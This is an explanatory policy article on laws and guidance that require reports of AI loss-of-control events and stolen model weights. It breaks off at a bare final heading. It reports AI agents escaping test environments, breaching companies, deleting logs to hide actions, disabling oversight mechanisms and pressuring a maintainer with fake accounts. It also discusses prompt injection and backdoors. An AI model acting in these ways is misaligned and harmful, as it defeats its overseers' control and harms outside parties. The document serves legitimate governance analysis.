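# Loss of control and stolen model weights as AI events that must be reported to governments

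## What a reportable AI event is and which rules require a report

An AI incident report is a formal notice to a government body that something has gone wrong with an AI system. The company that built or ran the system usually files it. California, New York and the European Union require these reports by law. Bills in the US Congress would add a federal requirement, but the White House began demanding reports in October 2026, before Congress had passed one.

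Two kinds of event recur across these texts. One is loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside the limits its developer or operator set, in a way they did not intend and may be unable to stop. The other is the theft or exposure of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a workshop deck from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes reporting from information sharing, the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. Unlike sharing, which needs no trigger, a report requires a qualifying event and must go to a designated authority.

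### Models, weights and agents

A modern AI model is a very large mathematical function. Its weights are the numbers inside it that training adjusts until the function turns inputs into useful outputs. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archive copy of the statute California enacted in September 2025, contains a similar definition. Training a leading model takes an enormous amount of computing, but its weights can be copied like any other large file. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer, who then cannot monitor its use or switch it off. Theft also leaves the original in place, which is one reason a developer may learn of it late.

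A frontier model is a model at or near the highest capability of its time. California law defines it more precisely, as a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. A processor doing a thousand trillion operations a second would need about 3,200 years to perform that many, so only organisations with very large numbers of such chips reach the threshold. Under the law, anyone who has trained or started to train such a model is a "frontier developer". New York uses the same figure. Computing power is only a rough measure of capability, though, and California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and annually after that, whether to change the definition. Rep. Nathaniel Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would instead let the Secretary of Commerce set "capability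 or other thresholds" by regulation.

An agent is a model that can act. The fullest official description is in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which NIST wrote with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. An agent there consists of at least one generative model plus software that equips it with tools, so that it can carry out actions in pursuit of a goal. It may run code, browse websites or send messages for hours with little human supervision. ("Super intelligence" is the term that a presidential order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to use for AI, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains.)

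AI agents have made loss of control a practical matter for regulators. In what the three agencies call a control incident, the AI system is the source of the problem, rather than the target as a computer system or its information would be in an ordinary cybersecurity incident. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* draws this distinction by comparing control incidents with the older statutory definition of a cyber incident. Under the agencies' guidance, an outsider who tricks an agent with planted instructions has not caused a control incident, because the outsider directed the agent to misbehave.

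Weight theft by an outsider fits the older pattern, in which the model is the target. But an agent could also copy its own model's weights out of the company, which researchers call self-exfiltration. The AI system would then be both source and target, and a rule written for only one of these patterns may handle the event badly.

### Risks, incidents and near misses

California's law handles risks and incidents through separate reporting channels. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Large developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of such risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months, even if nothing has gone wrong. An incident report is required only after a "critical safety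 incident" has occurred.

The federal guidance of October 2026 covers near misses, which are events that did not become control incidents but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Moran's bill is narrower. It would cover near misses in which a serious incident was reasonably likely and only circumstances unrelated to the developer's safeguards prevented it.

Suppose an engineer leaves a copy of a model's weights on a server open to the internet for a weekend, and nobody finds it. The developer would probably have to report this under Moran's near-miss clause, because only luck prevented a theft. The clause would not apply if the company's own scanner had closed the server on Friday evening, because a safeguard would have prevented the theft. The federal definition has no exception for safeguards that worked, but it covers only the conduct of agents, so it would not apply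 in either case, because a human left the server open.

The binding regimes mostly do not cover near misses. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, makes including them its first recommendation to legislators.

### From event to report

Every reporting rule follows the same sequence: an event occurs, someone notices it, someone decides that it meets the rule's definition, a deadline starts running, and a report reaches an authority.

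The event can happen in a public product, in training, in a test, or in a company's internal use of a model that nobody outside the company has seen. The federal practices focus on training and evaluation. California's report form must include whether the incident was associated with internal use.

Noticing an event is mostly up to the developer, whose staff and monitoring software are closest to the system, but others can notice one too. According to GovAI, the public learned of the recent incidents from independent research and from disclosures by AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators. California and New York also provide for reports from the public.

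The gap between an event and its discovery can be much longer than the gap between discovery and notice. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case in which a model from the developer Anthropic sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police during testing. The model submitted the tip in July 2026, Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police department learned of the incident in early October. The deadlines in the two state laws and the bills in Congress start when the developer knows of an event, so a deadline of any length would have affected only the time between detection and notice, not the two months before detection.

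The developer is the first to classify an event, and the classification depends on the rule. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. California officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, while OpenAI notified the EU authorities, according to GovAI.

Once an event qualifies, the two state laws give the developer between 24 hours and 15 days to report it, depending on the state and on whether lives are in danger. The report can be short, since California requires only the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened and the note on internal use. Moran's bill would require more, including any suspected attacker or failed safeguard, and the date or approximate period of discovery. To measure how long events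 go unnoticed, a regulator needs both the date of the event and the date of discovery. California's list omits the discovery date, and Moran's omits the event date, although the detailed description of the activity that the bill also calls for might supply it.

Both states exempt the reports from their public records laws. From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised, aggregated information each year about the incidents it has reviewed. New York's requirement starts a year later.

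### The instruments

Summaries of California's law disagree on who must report. The bill's title, "Artificial intelligence models: large developers", suggests that only the biggest companies must. In *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, Gluck writes that neither law is aimed at small developers, but that some obligations apply regardless of revenue.

Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, whatever its revenue. Section 22757.13(c) of the enacted text places this duty on "a frontier developer." The law separately defines a "large frontier developer" as one that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Only large frontier developers have certain other duties, such as publishing a safety framework.

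The confusion probably comes from the enforcement provisions, since the civil penalty for failing to report applies only to large developers. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* limits its penalty in the same way. A well-funded startup with little revenue could train a frontier model and be required to report to both states, but face no civil penalty under either law for failing to do so.

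The table is current as of December 2026. It includes the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill that would cover both events even if no one is hurt.

| Instrument | Legal status | Who reports | To whom | Coverage of the two events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Law, in force | Every frontier developer | California Office of Emergency Services | Both, in the main only after death or injury |
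| New York RAISE Act | Law, in force from 1 January 2027 | Every frontier developer whose model is developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York; academic research exempt | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Same as California |
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Law, enforceable for these models since 2 August 2026; the Code is voluntary | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The European Commission's AI Office | "Serious incidents", a category built on listed kinds of harm |
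| AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477) | Bill, introduced 25 June 2026 | Developers that the Commerce Department designates | Secretary of Commerce | Both, including attempts and some near misses |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Bill, introduced 23 July 2026; in House committee in September | Every frontier developer | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Both, with no injury condition |
| NIST, NSA and CISA key practices | Voluntary guidance, 16 October 2026 | Organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents | NIST and NSA; CISA where other law requires it | Loss of control, with near misses; weights where an agent takes them |
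| White House task force demand | Public demand, October 2026; no statute behind it | AI developers | Federal officials, through a channel still to be built | Incidents involving developers' models, in general terms |

Only two of these instruments are binding in December 2026, and one of them is a state law. New York's law becomes the third on January 1, 2027. The EU's reporting duty comes from the AI Act. Providers can meet it by following the Code, though artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that they may show compliance by other means. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

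The United States has no general federal duty to report either event. *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, a press release from the Office of Rep. Nathaniel Moran, criticizes the country's lack of a clear and formal mechanism for learning when something goes wrong. His bill and the FRONTIER Act will both lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027. The key practices issued by NIST, the NSA and CISA include one headed "Notify Government", but sharing information on control incidents with NIST and the NSA is voluntary, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Only the cyber reports that other laws already require must go to CISA.

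The White House demand is harder to classify. The task force, officially the Super Intelligence Force, said in October that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that its leaders warned they would not tolerate "delayed notification". The leaders discussed no new laws or rules at their first formal meeting on 15 October. They assigned Emil Michael, a defence under secretary, to build a channel for reports of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (in which users defeat a model's safeguards).

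Two days later, the head of the task force, Jay Clayton, cited an incident at Anthropic as an example of why it was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The task force's recommendations are due within 120 days, by early or mid-February 2027, depending on whether the count starts from its creation or its charter. Until then, a developer that ignores the demand risks the government's displeasure and whatever pressure the White House can apply, which may be considerable, but the demand is not a legal duty with a defined trigger.

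The state laws could make voluntary federal guidance binding on developers that choose to report under it. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its reporting standards are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer may then comply with that document instead of the state's standards, but a developer that chooses this option and then fails to follow the document would violate California law. New York's statute offers the same option but requires developers to send the state a copy of any federal report when they file it. California's statute has no such requirement, so the state might not receive a report.

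Two other bills in Congress come close to the subject but are not in the table. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Reps. Ted Lieu and Moran, would require companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue to report "serious safety incidents" to the Department of Homeland Security, according to press coverage republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026). That phrase does not by itself establish that the bill covers loss of control or stolen weights. The bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal lists loss of control among its "adverse AI incidents", but according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the term defines what the Department of Energy would have to test for, not what developers must report.

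Governments elsewhere are still at the proposal stage. On 28 October 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested a small international reporting pilot that would start with common incident categories, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*. Australia went a little further in November, after an OpenAI agent gained access to a government agency's data. The government accepted a review's recommendation to consider mandatory notification within set timeframes, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, which relays The Guardian's reporting.

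## Why governments ask to be told of these two events

California's reporting law, SB 53, grew out of Governor Gavin Newsom's 2024 veto of SB 1047, a bill that would have required frontier developers to build a shutdown capability and banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), its analysis of the later bill, Newsom accepted the danger but wanted rules based on "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI. He then convened a working group of experts. In June 2025 its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended a system for reporting adverse events. SB 53 put much of the group's advice into law.

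A reporting duty is a fairly good answer to critics who had argued that the evidence was too thin to justify AI regulation, because it collects evidence without restricting what developers build. But this supports incident reports in general. The working group's chapter on reporting was mainly about harm from released products, and the group covered the theft of weights elsewhere, under what developers should disclose about their security. Singling out stolen weights and loss of control needs further arguments, which don't support both events equally.

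### Nobody can recall copied weights

The developer's filters on requests and answers do not apply to a stolen copy of the model, and its staff cannot close the account of someone who misuses the copy. The model's training to refuse dangerous requests is part of the weights, so the copy keeps it, but whoever holds the weights can train it away. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection similarly said that when a developer publishes a model's weights, outsiders can easily alter the model and the developer cannot fully shut it down "under any circumstance".

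The theft of model weights is permanent, and reporting it to a government will not bring them back. The case for requiring a report therefore depends on whether anyone can do something useful after the theft. It also depends on how far closed models are ahead of open ones, because a thief gains little from stealing a model when an equally capable one is free to download.

Loss of control is usually easier to reverse than weight theft, because a developer can normally stop an agent that runs on the developer's own machines. It is still urgent because the agent may do harm before it is stopped, perhaps to people outside the company who don't know it exists. If a model copied its own weights out of the company (self-exfiltration), the developer would face both problems at once.

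In 2025 the drafters had mostly test results as evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites OpenAI's finding that its o1 model tried to switch off an oversight mechanism in 5% of tests where it had reason to expect a shutdown. The working group thought none of the report's examples was likely to show an immediate risk. By the autumn of 2026 AI agents had broken into the systems of real companies, so legislators no longer had to rely on tests alone.

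### Who else could raise the alarm

Outsiders cannot see someone copying model weights or an AI agent getting around its restrictions during training, as they could see a fire at a chemical plant. Public databases of AI incidents do not solve this problem, because they mostly collect what the media have already reported, which is probably a small fraction of the total, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The working group compared AI developers with tobacco and energy companies, which knew more about the dangers of their products than the public did.

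People outside the developer can sometimes detect these events too. CNA reported in September 2026 that outside researchers had identified further incidents that allegedly involved agents linked to OpenAI. Employees can also speak up. SB 53 protects whistleblowers, and the Center for AI Safety's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* argues that the state will have to rely on them to learn whether companies comply.

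An outsider can also see an event without recognising that an AI agent caused it. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* reports that one of Anthropic's test models submitted 20 visa applications through the US State Department's public website in 2026, and that Anthropic informed the department. A visa application looks much the same whether a person or an agent sent it. The argument that governments need reports because they cannot see these events themselves is therefore strongest for events that stay inside the company, which include most thefts of weights. It is weaker when an agent attacks someone who keeps good logs.

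### What a government can do with early notice

The sponsors' main argument is that reporting would give early warning. Rep. Nathaniel Moran described his bill as an early-warning mechanism for policymakers, according to PYMNTS, citing Reuters. In the press release from Moran's office, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, wanted leaders to be able to respond "before incidents become bigger threats". Their options for responding depend on the event.

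Warning potential victims is the most convincing use of these reports. If an agent has found a hole in widely used software, everyone else who runs that software can close it once they know. MeriTalk (2026) reports that Jay Clayton of the White House task force said officials had told Anthropic to help the organisations its agents had affected and to "patch their systems". A warning could also help after weights are stolen. The developer still has the original, so it can find out which attacks the stolen copy can carry out and alert the most likely targets.

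Tracing a thief is harder, but governments have means that companies lack. A company's security team may find that a large file left the company, and an intelligence service may know who received it. Moran's bill in the U.S. House of Representatives would let the Commerce Department pass reports to intelligence agencies and the police. Identifying the thief would help the government prepare for attacks from that source, though it would not recover the weights.

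Containment has the weakest support in current law. SB 53 does not even require developers to be able to shut down their models. The AI Kill Switch Act would add that requirement and let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down, suspend or slow a model, according to *OpenAI Cyber Incident Fuels Capitol Hill Action* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office. Such an order could stop an agent still running on the developer's machines, but not a copy held by someone else.

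All of these uses require the report to reach the right people quickly. The draft that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection examined in July 2025 gave developers 15 days to report and sent every report to the state's Attorney General. Fifteen days would have been enough for record-keeping alone, but the committee questioned whether the Attorney General's office could respond to an imminent threat. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, agreed that developers should alert law enforcement first in urgent cases.

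The White House task force gives a broader reason, calling it a national-security duty to report and fix these incidents, according to UA.News. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 may help explain this view. It pushed the military and intelligence agencies to adopt advanced AI faster and told them to guard frontier models from foreign adversaries, according to GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). An adversary that had the weights of a model used by the armed forces could experiment in private until it found inputs that reliably mislead the model. A developer can estimate its own business losses from a theft but is badly placed to judge this kind of risk.

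### Learning from pooled reports

Reports from many companies can reveal a shared weakness that each company would mistake for an isolated problem. Regulators can also learn about kinds of harm that nobody thought to list in advance. The working group cites precedents such as the Aviation Safety Reporting System, in which NASA collects confidential reports for the Federal Aviation Administration. The California committee followed the same reasoning when it added the annual public summary, since otherwise only the Attorney General would have seen the reports.

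Pooling anonymized incident reports suits frontier AI less well than aviation. Frontier AI has few developers, so a summary vague enough to hide which company had the incident may be too vague for the others to learn from. A law that requires reports only after a death or an injury will also produce few reports to pool.

Learning from incidents does not necessarily require mandatory reporting. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* describes a bill that would have NIST set up a voluntary programme and a national database of AI flaws. The database would contain only what companies chose to submit, so it could not show how common an event is, but it might still be good enough for finding recurring technical faults. The value of pooling reports justifies having a reporting system, but the main reason for a legal duty to report these two events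 has to be the need to act quickly on something that others may not see.

### What existing US law misses

Under Securities and Exchange Commission rules, public companies in the United States must already disclose a cyber incident within four business days of determining that it is material to investors, as CNA explains. The company makes that determination itself, and may do so well after it discovers the incident. A developer whose shares do not trade publicly has no such duty. Even at a public company, an agent that escapes from a test and does little damage could matter a great deal to a security agency without affecting the share price.

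Every state also has a breach-notification law, but these laws cover certain types of personal information, such as the details in customer records. They would not normally cover a file of model weights. If an AI agent broke into another company and reached its customers' data, that company might have to notify those customers, but the agent's developer would not necessarily have to tell anyone.

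Suppose a privately held developer discovers that someone has copied the weights of an unreleased model, but nobody is hurt and no personal data has leaked. The developer would not have to report the theft under securities rules or data breach laws. California's SB 53 would not require a report either, because the theft would not meet its harm threshold.

Consumer-protection and product-liability laws can determine who pays for harm from AI, and the Federal Trade Commission could also pursue a company that misled people about its safety. But these laws mostly apply after the damage, and only once somebody has found out what happened. Clayton has argued that they can already deal with harm from AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*, though less than three weeks later he was considering mandatory reporting.

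The administration's AI framework, its first attempt at oversight, also had no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents caused by models they had not yet released, according to sources quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

### The comparison with dangerous pathogens

In the United States, the federal Select Agent regulations already require laboratories that hold listed pathogens and toxins, such as the Ebola virus and the bacterium that causes anthrax, to report thefts and escapes even if no one has been harmed. A laboratory that discovers a theft or loss must immediately notify law enforcement and either the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention or the Department of Agriculture, even if it later recovers the material. It must also report any release beyond the primary containment barriers.

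The two triggers correspond closely to stolen weights and loss of control. The working group drew a related lesson from biosecurity, where rules govern a laboratory's internal research even if it releases nothing to the public. The group wanted AI oversight to cover internal testing too.

The comparison breaks down over how much the authorities know beforehand. They list a pathogen because they know what it does, so the laboratory need not assess the danger before picking up the phone. Nobody has an equivalent list of dangerous models. Laboratories must also register and keep inventories, which makes a missing vial easier to notice than a copied file. (The difference is smaller than it looks, since a thief could take a drop from a vial, grow more and leave the count unchanged.)

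Escape is also harder to define for software than for a pathogen, which is either inside its sealed cabinet or outside it. An agent's limits consist partly of instructions and permissions, which its operator may have written carelessly, and many agents need internet access to do their jobs.

The largest difference is that health authorities can respond to a report by tracing contacts, isolating people and treating those exposed, while few comparable measures exist for stolen weights. The pathogen rules are a good precedent for requiring notice before harm occurs, but they are little help in predicting how much that notice will achieve.

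### Objections to mandatory notice

A broad duty could leave officials with too many trivial reports. The working group warned that overly inclusive criteria in other fields "risk drowning signal in noise", and it advised starting with a narrow set of harms and widening it later. The danger is small for weights because, although companies face constant attempts to get into their systems, Moran's bill would count an attempted theft only if it had a credible prospect of success.

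Loss of control is more of a problem because the same bill covers a model's attempts to deceive its operators or get around safeguards. If agents did this in one session out of 100,000, a developer running ten million sessions a day would have 100 reportable events daily. Legislators can require the behaviour to be "significant", as the federal guidance does, but this leads to arguments over what counts. A harm threshold would limit the number of reports more cleanly, but it would also remove the early warning.

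Reports can help attackers, since a description of how intruders reached one company's weights would be useful to anyone planning to steal another's. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* distinguishes general accounts of risk, which developers can publish, from specific vulnerabilities, which they should first disclose to those able to fix them. It considers sensitive disclosure to a government low-risk if the government keeps the information secure, which is a large assumption. California's "short and plain statement" would give little help to either a thief or an investigator. But when reports are kept secret, other developers cannot fix weaknesses they never hear about. The federal guidance therefore calls for companies to share details with the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible, according to The Vanguard USA.

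The remaining complaint is that developers would have to do paperwork for events that harmed nobody. The working group replied that a company bears this burden only when an event occurs, and that regulators can ask for less detail about minor events. Under Moran's bill, a developer could file an incomplete first report, and the government generally could not use it to regulate or penalise the developer. The case for reporting before any harm is stronger for stolen weights, because the harm may come months later from someone nobody connects with the theft. A duty to report only after harm occurs may therefore never apply.

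Reporting also costs governments money. The working group cites an estimate that handling mandatory cyber-incident reports would cost the federal government billions of dollars over ten years, although that system covers critical infrastructure across many industries, and frontier AI has only a few developers. Duplicate reporting may be the more practical burden. The working group wanted reporting systems consolidated to prevent "reporting fatigue", but one event could soon require separate reports to two states and the EU.

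## How the rules define loss of control

California's SB 53 requires developers to report "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" but does not define loss of control, so the phrase has only its ordinary meaning. In AGORA's copy, the statute defines model weight, deployment and property, and its opening findings list loss of control among the dangers of advanced AI. New York's law repeats the clause word for word, also without a definition.

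"Loss of control" has no settled ordinary meaning. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, uses the term for situations in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. The EU's Code of Practice describes something narrower, in which people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. If an agent breaks out of its test environment and the developer shuts it down an hour later, oversight failed during that hour, but the developer could still shut the agent down throughout. A company could argue in good faith that this was a loss of control or that it wasn't.

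A hypothetical case helps compare the definitions. A developer asks an agent to speed up a slow program on its internal network. The agent finds an employee's password in a file, uses it to rent computers from an outside cloud company, and deletes the log entries that would reveal the rental. An accountant notices the bill a week later, and nobody has been injured.

### Which system acted, and which limit it crossed

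The two state laws cover frontier models, meaning those above the computing threshold. The federal guidance of October 2026 covers agents, and its definition has no such threshold. NIST, NSA and CISA note that an agent system may contain several sub-agents and software that coordinates them. The difference matters if a small, cheap model inside the system rented the computers while the frontier model only planned the work. The federal definition would cover the whole system. California only encourages developers to report incidents involving models below its threshold, so a developer could argue that the frontier model had done nothing wrong.

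The federal definition requires that an agent's actions "compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures" that the operator imposed either to set the scope of the task or to ensure human oversight. In the invented case, the agent went beyond its task when it rented the computers and undermined oversight when it deleted the log entries, and either act would meet this requirement.

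The word "implicit" matters because operators don't write down every restriction. The developer never told the agent to leave other people's passwords alone, because no employee would need to be told. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion piece, gives the example of a purchasing agent that may compare offers but may not place an order, even though its account might allow both. If only written rules counted, operators who gave vague instructions would have fewer incidents than careful ones. The drawback is that the operator decides after the event what it had implicitly forbidden. The three agencies try to limit this by advising operators to state the task's scope and restrictions clearly beforehand.

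Rep. Nathaniel Moran's bill has a shorter list of limits. It covers models that attempt to evade human oversight or resist shutdown, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, which reproduces the sponsor's announcement. Deleting the log entries would count, but renting the computers might not, unless the agent did so to work where nobody was watching. Because the bill covers attempts, a developer would also have to report an agent that tried to delete its logs and failed.

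California's loss-of-control clause does not specify whose control the model must escape. Many agents are run by the developer's customers. If a hospital's agent exceeded the limits the hospital had set and injured a patient, the hospital would have lost control of it, while the developer could still cut off the agent's access to the model. Elsewhere the statute describes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", which supports counting the hospital's loss of control. But only the developer has to report, and it may never hear about the injury.

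### Who instructed the agent

The federal definition also requires the agent's actions to be "uninstructed", meaning that neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed them. The agencies give two examples of instructed actions, which therefore are not the primary cause of a control incident. One is adversarial prompt injection, in which someone plants text that an agent reads and follows as an order. The other is an intentionally backdoored model, which someone has altered so that a hidden trigger makes it misbehave.

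This exclusion fits how NIST was already sorting AI incidents. NIST's slide deck *AI incident response sketching problem space* proposed separating attacks on AI systems from harm that AI systems cause through misuse or malfunction. It classed prompt injection as an attack, along with model theft and tampering with training data. NIST is considering the same division for its main incident-response guidance, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and a possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions.

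One practical reason for the separation is that the two kinds of event require different investigations. After a prompt injection, investigators look for the planted text and the person who planted it, and they close the route it took to the agent. If nobody instructed the agent to act as it did, they must instead examine the model's training, instructions and permissions. National Law Review describes the test as whether the agent itself departed from its mandate. Mixing the two would also make the federal data less useful, because a rise in control incidents could mean either that models were becoming less reliable or that attackers were becoming more active.

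A co-founder of the security company Mitiga lists this exclusion among the guidance's "blind spots" in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* His company stands to gain from wider concern about agents, but he is right that a break-in does the victim the same damage whoever prompted it. The agencies could reply that a prompt injection is still a cybersecurity incident, which other rules may cover.

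That reply works less well when the causes are mixed. An attacker might plant text instructing an agent to open one file, and the agent might also copy the whole folder and email the company's customers, which the attacker never requested. Under the agencies' phrase "primary cause", the later actions could still be treated as uninstructed, but someone has to decide where the attacker's instruction ended. Backdoors raise a different problem, because an employee could plant one and leave the company years before the operator finds that it cannot direct the agent. This would not count as a control incident, although most people would call it loss of control.

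At first, a response team may know that an agent did something forbidden but not why. Ruling out prompt injection could mean checking everything the agent had read. An agent can also mistake harmless text for an instruction. If it read "delete old records" in a manual and did so, the action would count as uninstructed because no adversary had directed it.

New York's first version of the RAISE Act, which legislators passed in June 2025, handled instruction differently. According to the law firm Hunton's summary, *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), a "safety incident" could consist of a frontier model autonomously engaging in behaviour "other than at the request of a user". The clause would probably have covered prompt injection, because an attacker who plants text on a web page is not the user. It would also have covered much ordinary behaviour, since agents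 routinely take steps that nobody requested and during training there is often no user. The bill therefore needed a second condition, about risk, to exclude harmless actions.

SB 53 sets no condition about whether someone instructed the AI to act as it did. If a prompt injection led an agent to injure someone, California might well treat the event as loss of control while the federal agencies treated it as an attack.

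### Deception and behaviour in tests

SB 53 has a separate clause for models that deceive their developers, which applies even if no one is injured. It covers a model that uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". The amended New York law has the same clause.

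In the invented case, the agent deleted log entries to hide what it had done, and nobody was testing it for deception. The developer would have to decide whether this showed a materially higher risk of a catastrophe, as the statute defines one. Engineers might disagree about whether a model willing to hide a small bill would also hide something worse. The statute gives no baseline for measuring the increase in risk, and the developer makes the first judgement, so a cautious company would report much more often than a relaxed one with the same models.

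The clause applies only to deception of the developer. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) reports that in July 2026, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a cybersecurity evaluation, then created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The fake accounts deceived the maintainer, but the clause would not cover the event unless the model also misled Anthropic in order to defeat Anthropic's controls. The clause might also not cover an agent that openly disabled its monitoring software, because the agent would not have deceived anyone.

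The exception for tests is sensible. Safety teams design tests to find out whether a model will lie, and without the exception every lie they elicited could become a reportable incident. A developer could then reduce its reports by testing less. The exception is also narrow. It covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception, so it would not cover a lie that a model told its developer during a test of its coding ability.

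The federal definition has no exception for tests, but the word "uninstructed" excludes some of them. If an evaluator tells an agent to attack a practice server, that attack is instructed, but if the agent goes on to attack a real company's server, the second attack is not. Traps are harder to classify. For example, an evaluator might plant a fake memo saying the model will be replaced, then watch whether the model disables a fake monitor. Disabling it would be uninstructed and would seem to meet the definition, even though it threatened nothing real. The evaluator could argue that the action is not "significant", or that a fake monitor is not a control. California's explicit exception for tests handles this case more clearly.

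### How serious the act must be

"Significant" is the main filter in the federal definition, but the guidance does not yet set a numerical threshold for it. The agencies list severity scores as future work and, in the meantime, advise each organisation to set its own indicators, criteria and scoring for incidents and near misses. Two developers could therefore follow the guidance conscientiously and still classify identical events differently. Eurasia Review warns of a related problem, in which one company reports a safety anomaly, another calls a similar event a cyber incident and a third calls it a research artefact.

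This vagueness does limited harm while the guidance is voluntary, but the definition may be used elsewhere. National Law Review expects it to shape contracts, insurance questionnaires and the evidence parties demand in lawsuits. If California or New York accepted the guidance in place of its own reporting standards, the interpretation of "significant" would also help determine whether a developer had broken the law.

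New York's 2025 bill counted unrequested behaviour only if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. It had to result from either the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or conduct by a model, without meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a person did it with intent, recklessness or gross negligence. Developers had to report such evidence even if no critical harm had occurred. In the invented case, the agent's behaviour was unrequested, since nobody asked it to rent computers, but its developer would have had to consider whether the theft of a password was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

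The same bill listed the "critical failure of any technical or administrative controls" as a safety incident, subject to the same condition about risk. This would have covered a broken containment system regardless of what the model was trying to do. Developers can often confirm that a barrier failed well before they understand why an agent went through it, so this was probably the easier of the two clauses to apply.

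Moran's bill would leave much of the definition to the Commerce Department, which would set thresholds with advice from developers, academic researchers and security officials. Some of the things the bill lists as reportable are capabilities rather than events. For example, a developer would have to report evidence that a model could, on its own, speed up the development of more powerful AI, even if the model had obeyed every instruction.

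### Control incidents and near misses

A federal control incident can happen entirely inside a company, because the agencies specify that the agent's actions "may or may not affect an external party". They also give examples outside cybersecurity, such as moving physical machinery without authorisation, contacting outsiders or making financial transactions. Another is an agent exploiting a weakness that a person created by mistake. In the invented case, the rental would still be a control incident even though an employee made it easier by leaving a password in a file.

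A near miss only risks becoming a control incident, and the boundary between the two depends on what counts as compromising a policy. Suppose a firewall had blocked the agent's connection to the cloud company. The event could count as an incident, because the agent would still have broken the developer's rule against using other people's passwords, or as a near miss, because the firewall would have stopped the connection. The agencies invite voluntary reports of both, so a developer can describe what happened without deciding which it was. A mandatory rule that covered only completed incidents would have to define the boundary more precisely.

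Other organisations define incidents by harm instead. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, separates AI incidents, which involve actual harm, from hazards, which could plausibly lead to it. Eurasia Review uses "near miss" much as the OECD uses "hazard" when it discusses the British tests of July 2026, in which agents took unauthorised real-world actions in 10 of 122 runs but investigators found no resulting harm. Under the federal definition, though, at least the most serious of these cases looks like a completed control incident, because the agent had already gone outside the test and pressured a real person. Comparing incident counts from different databases therefore requires knowing how each one defines an incident.

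### How the harm threshold entered the law

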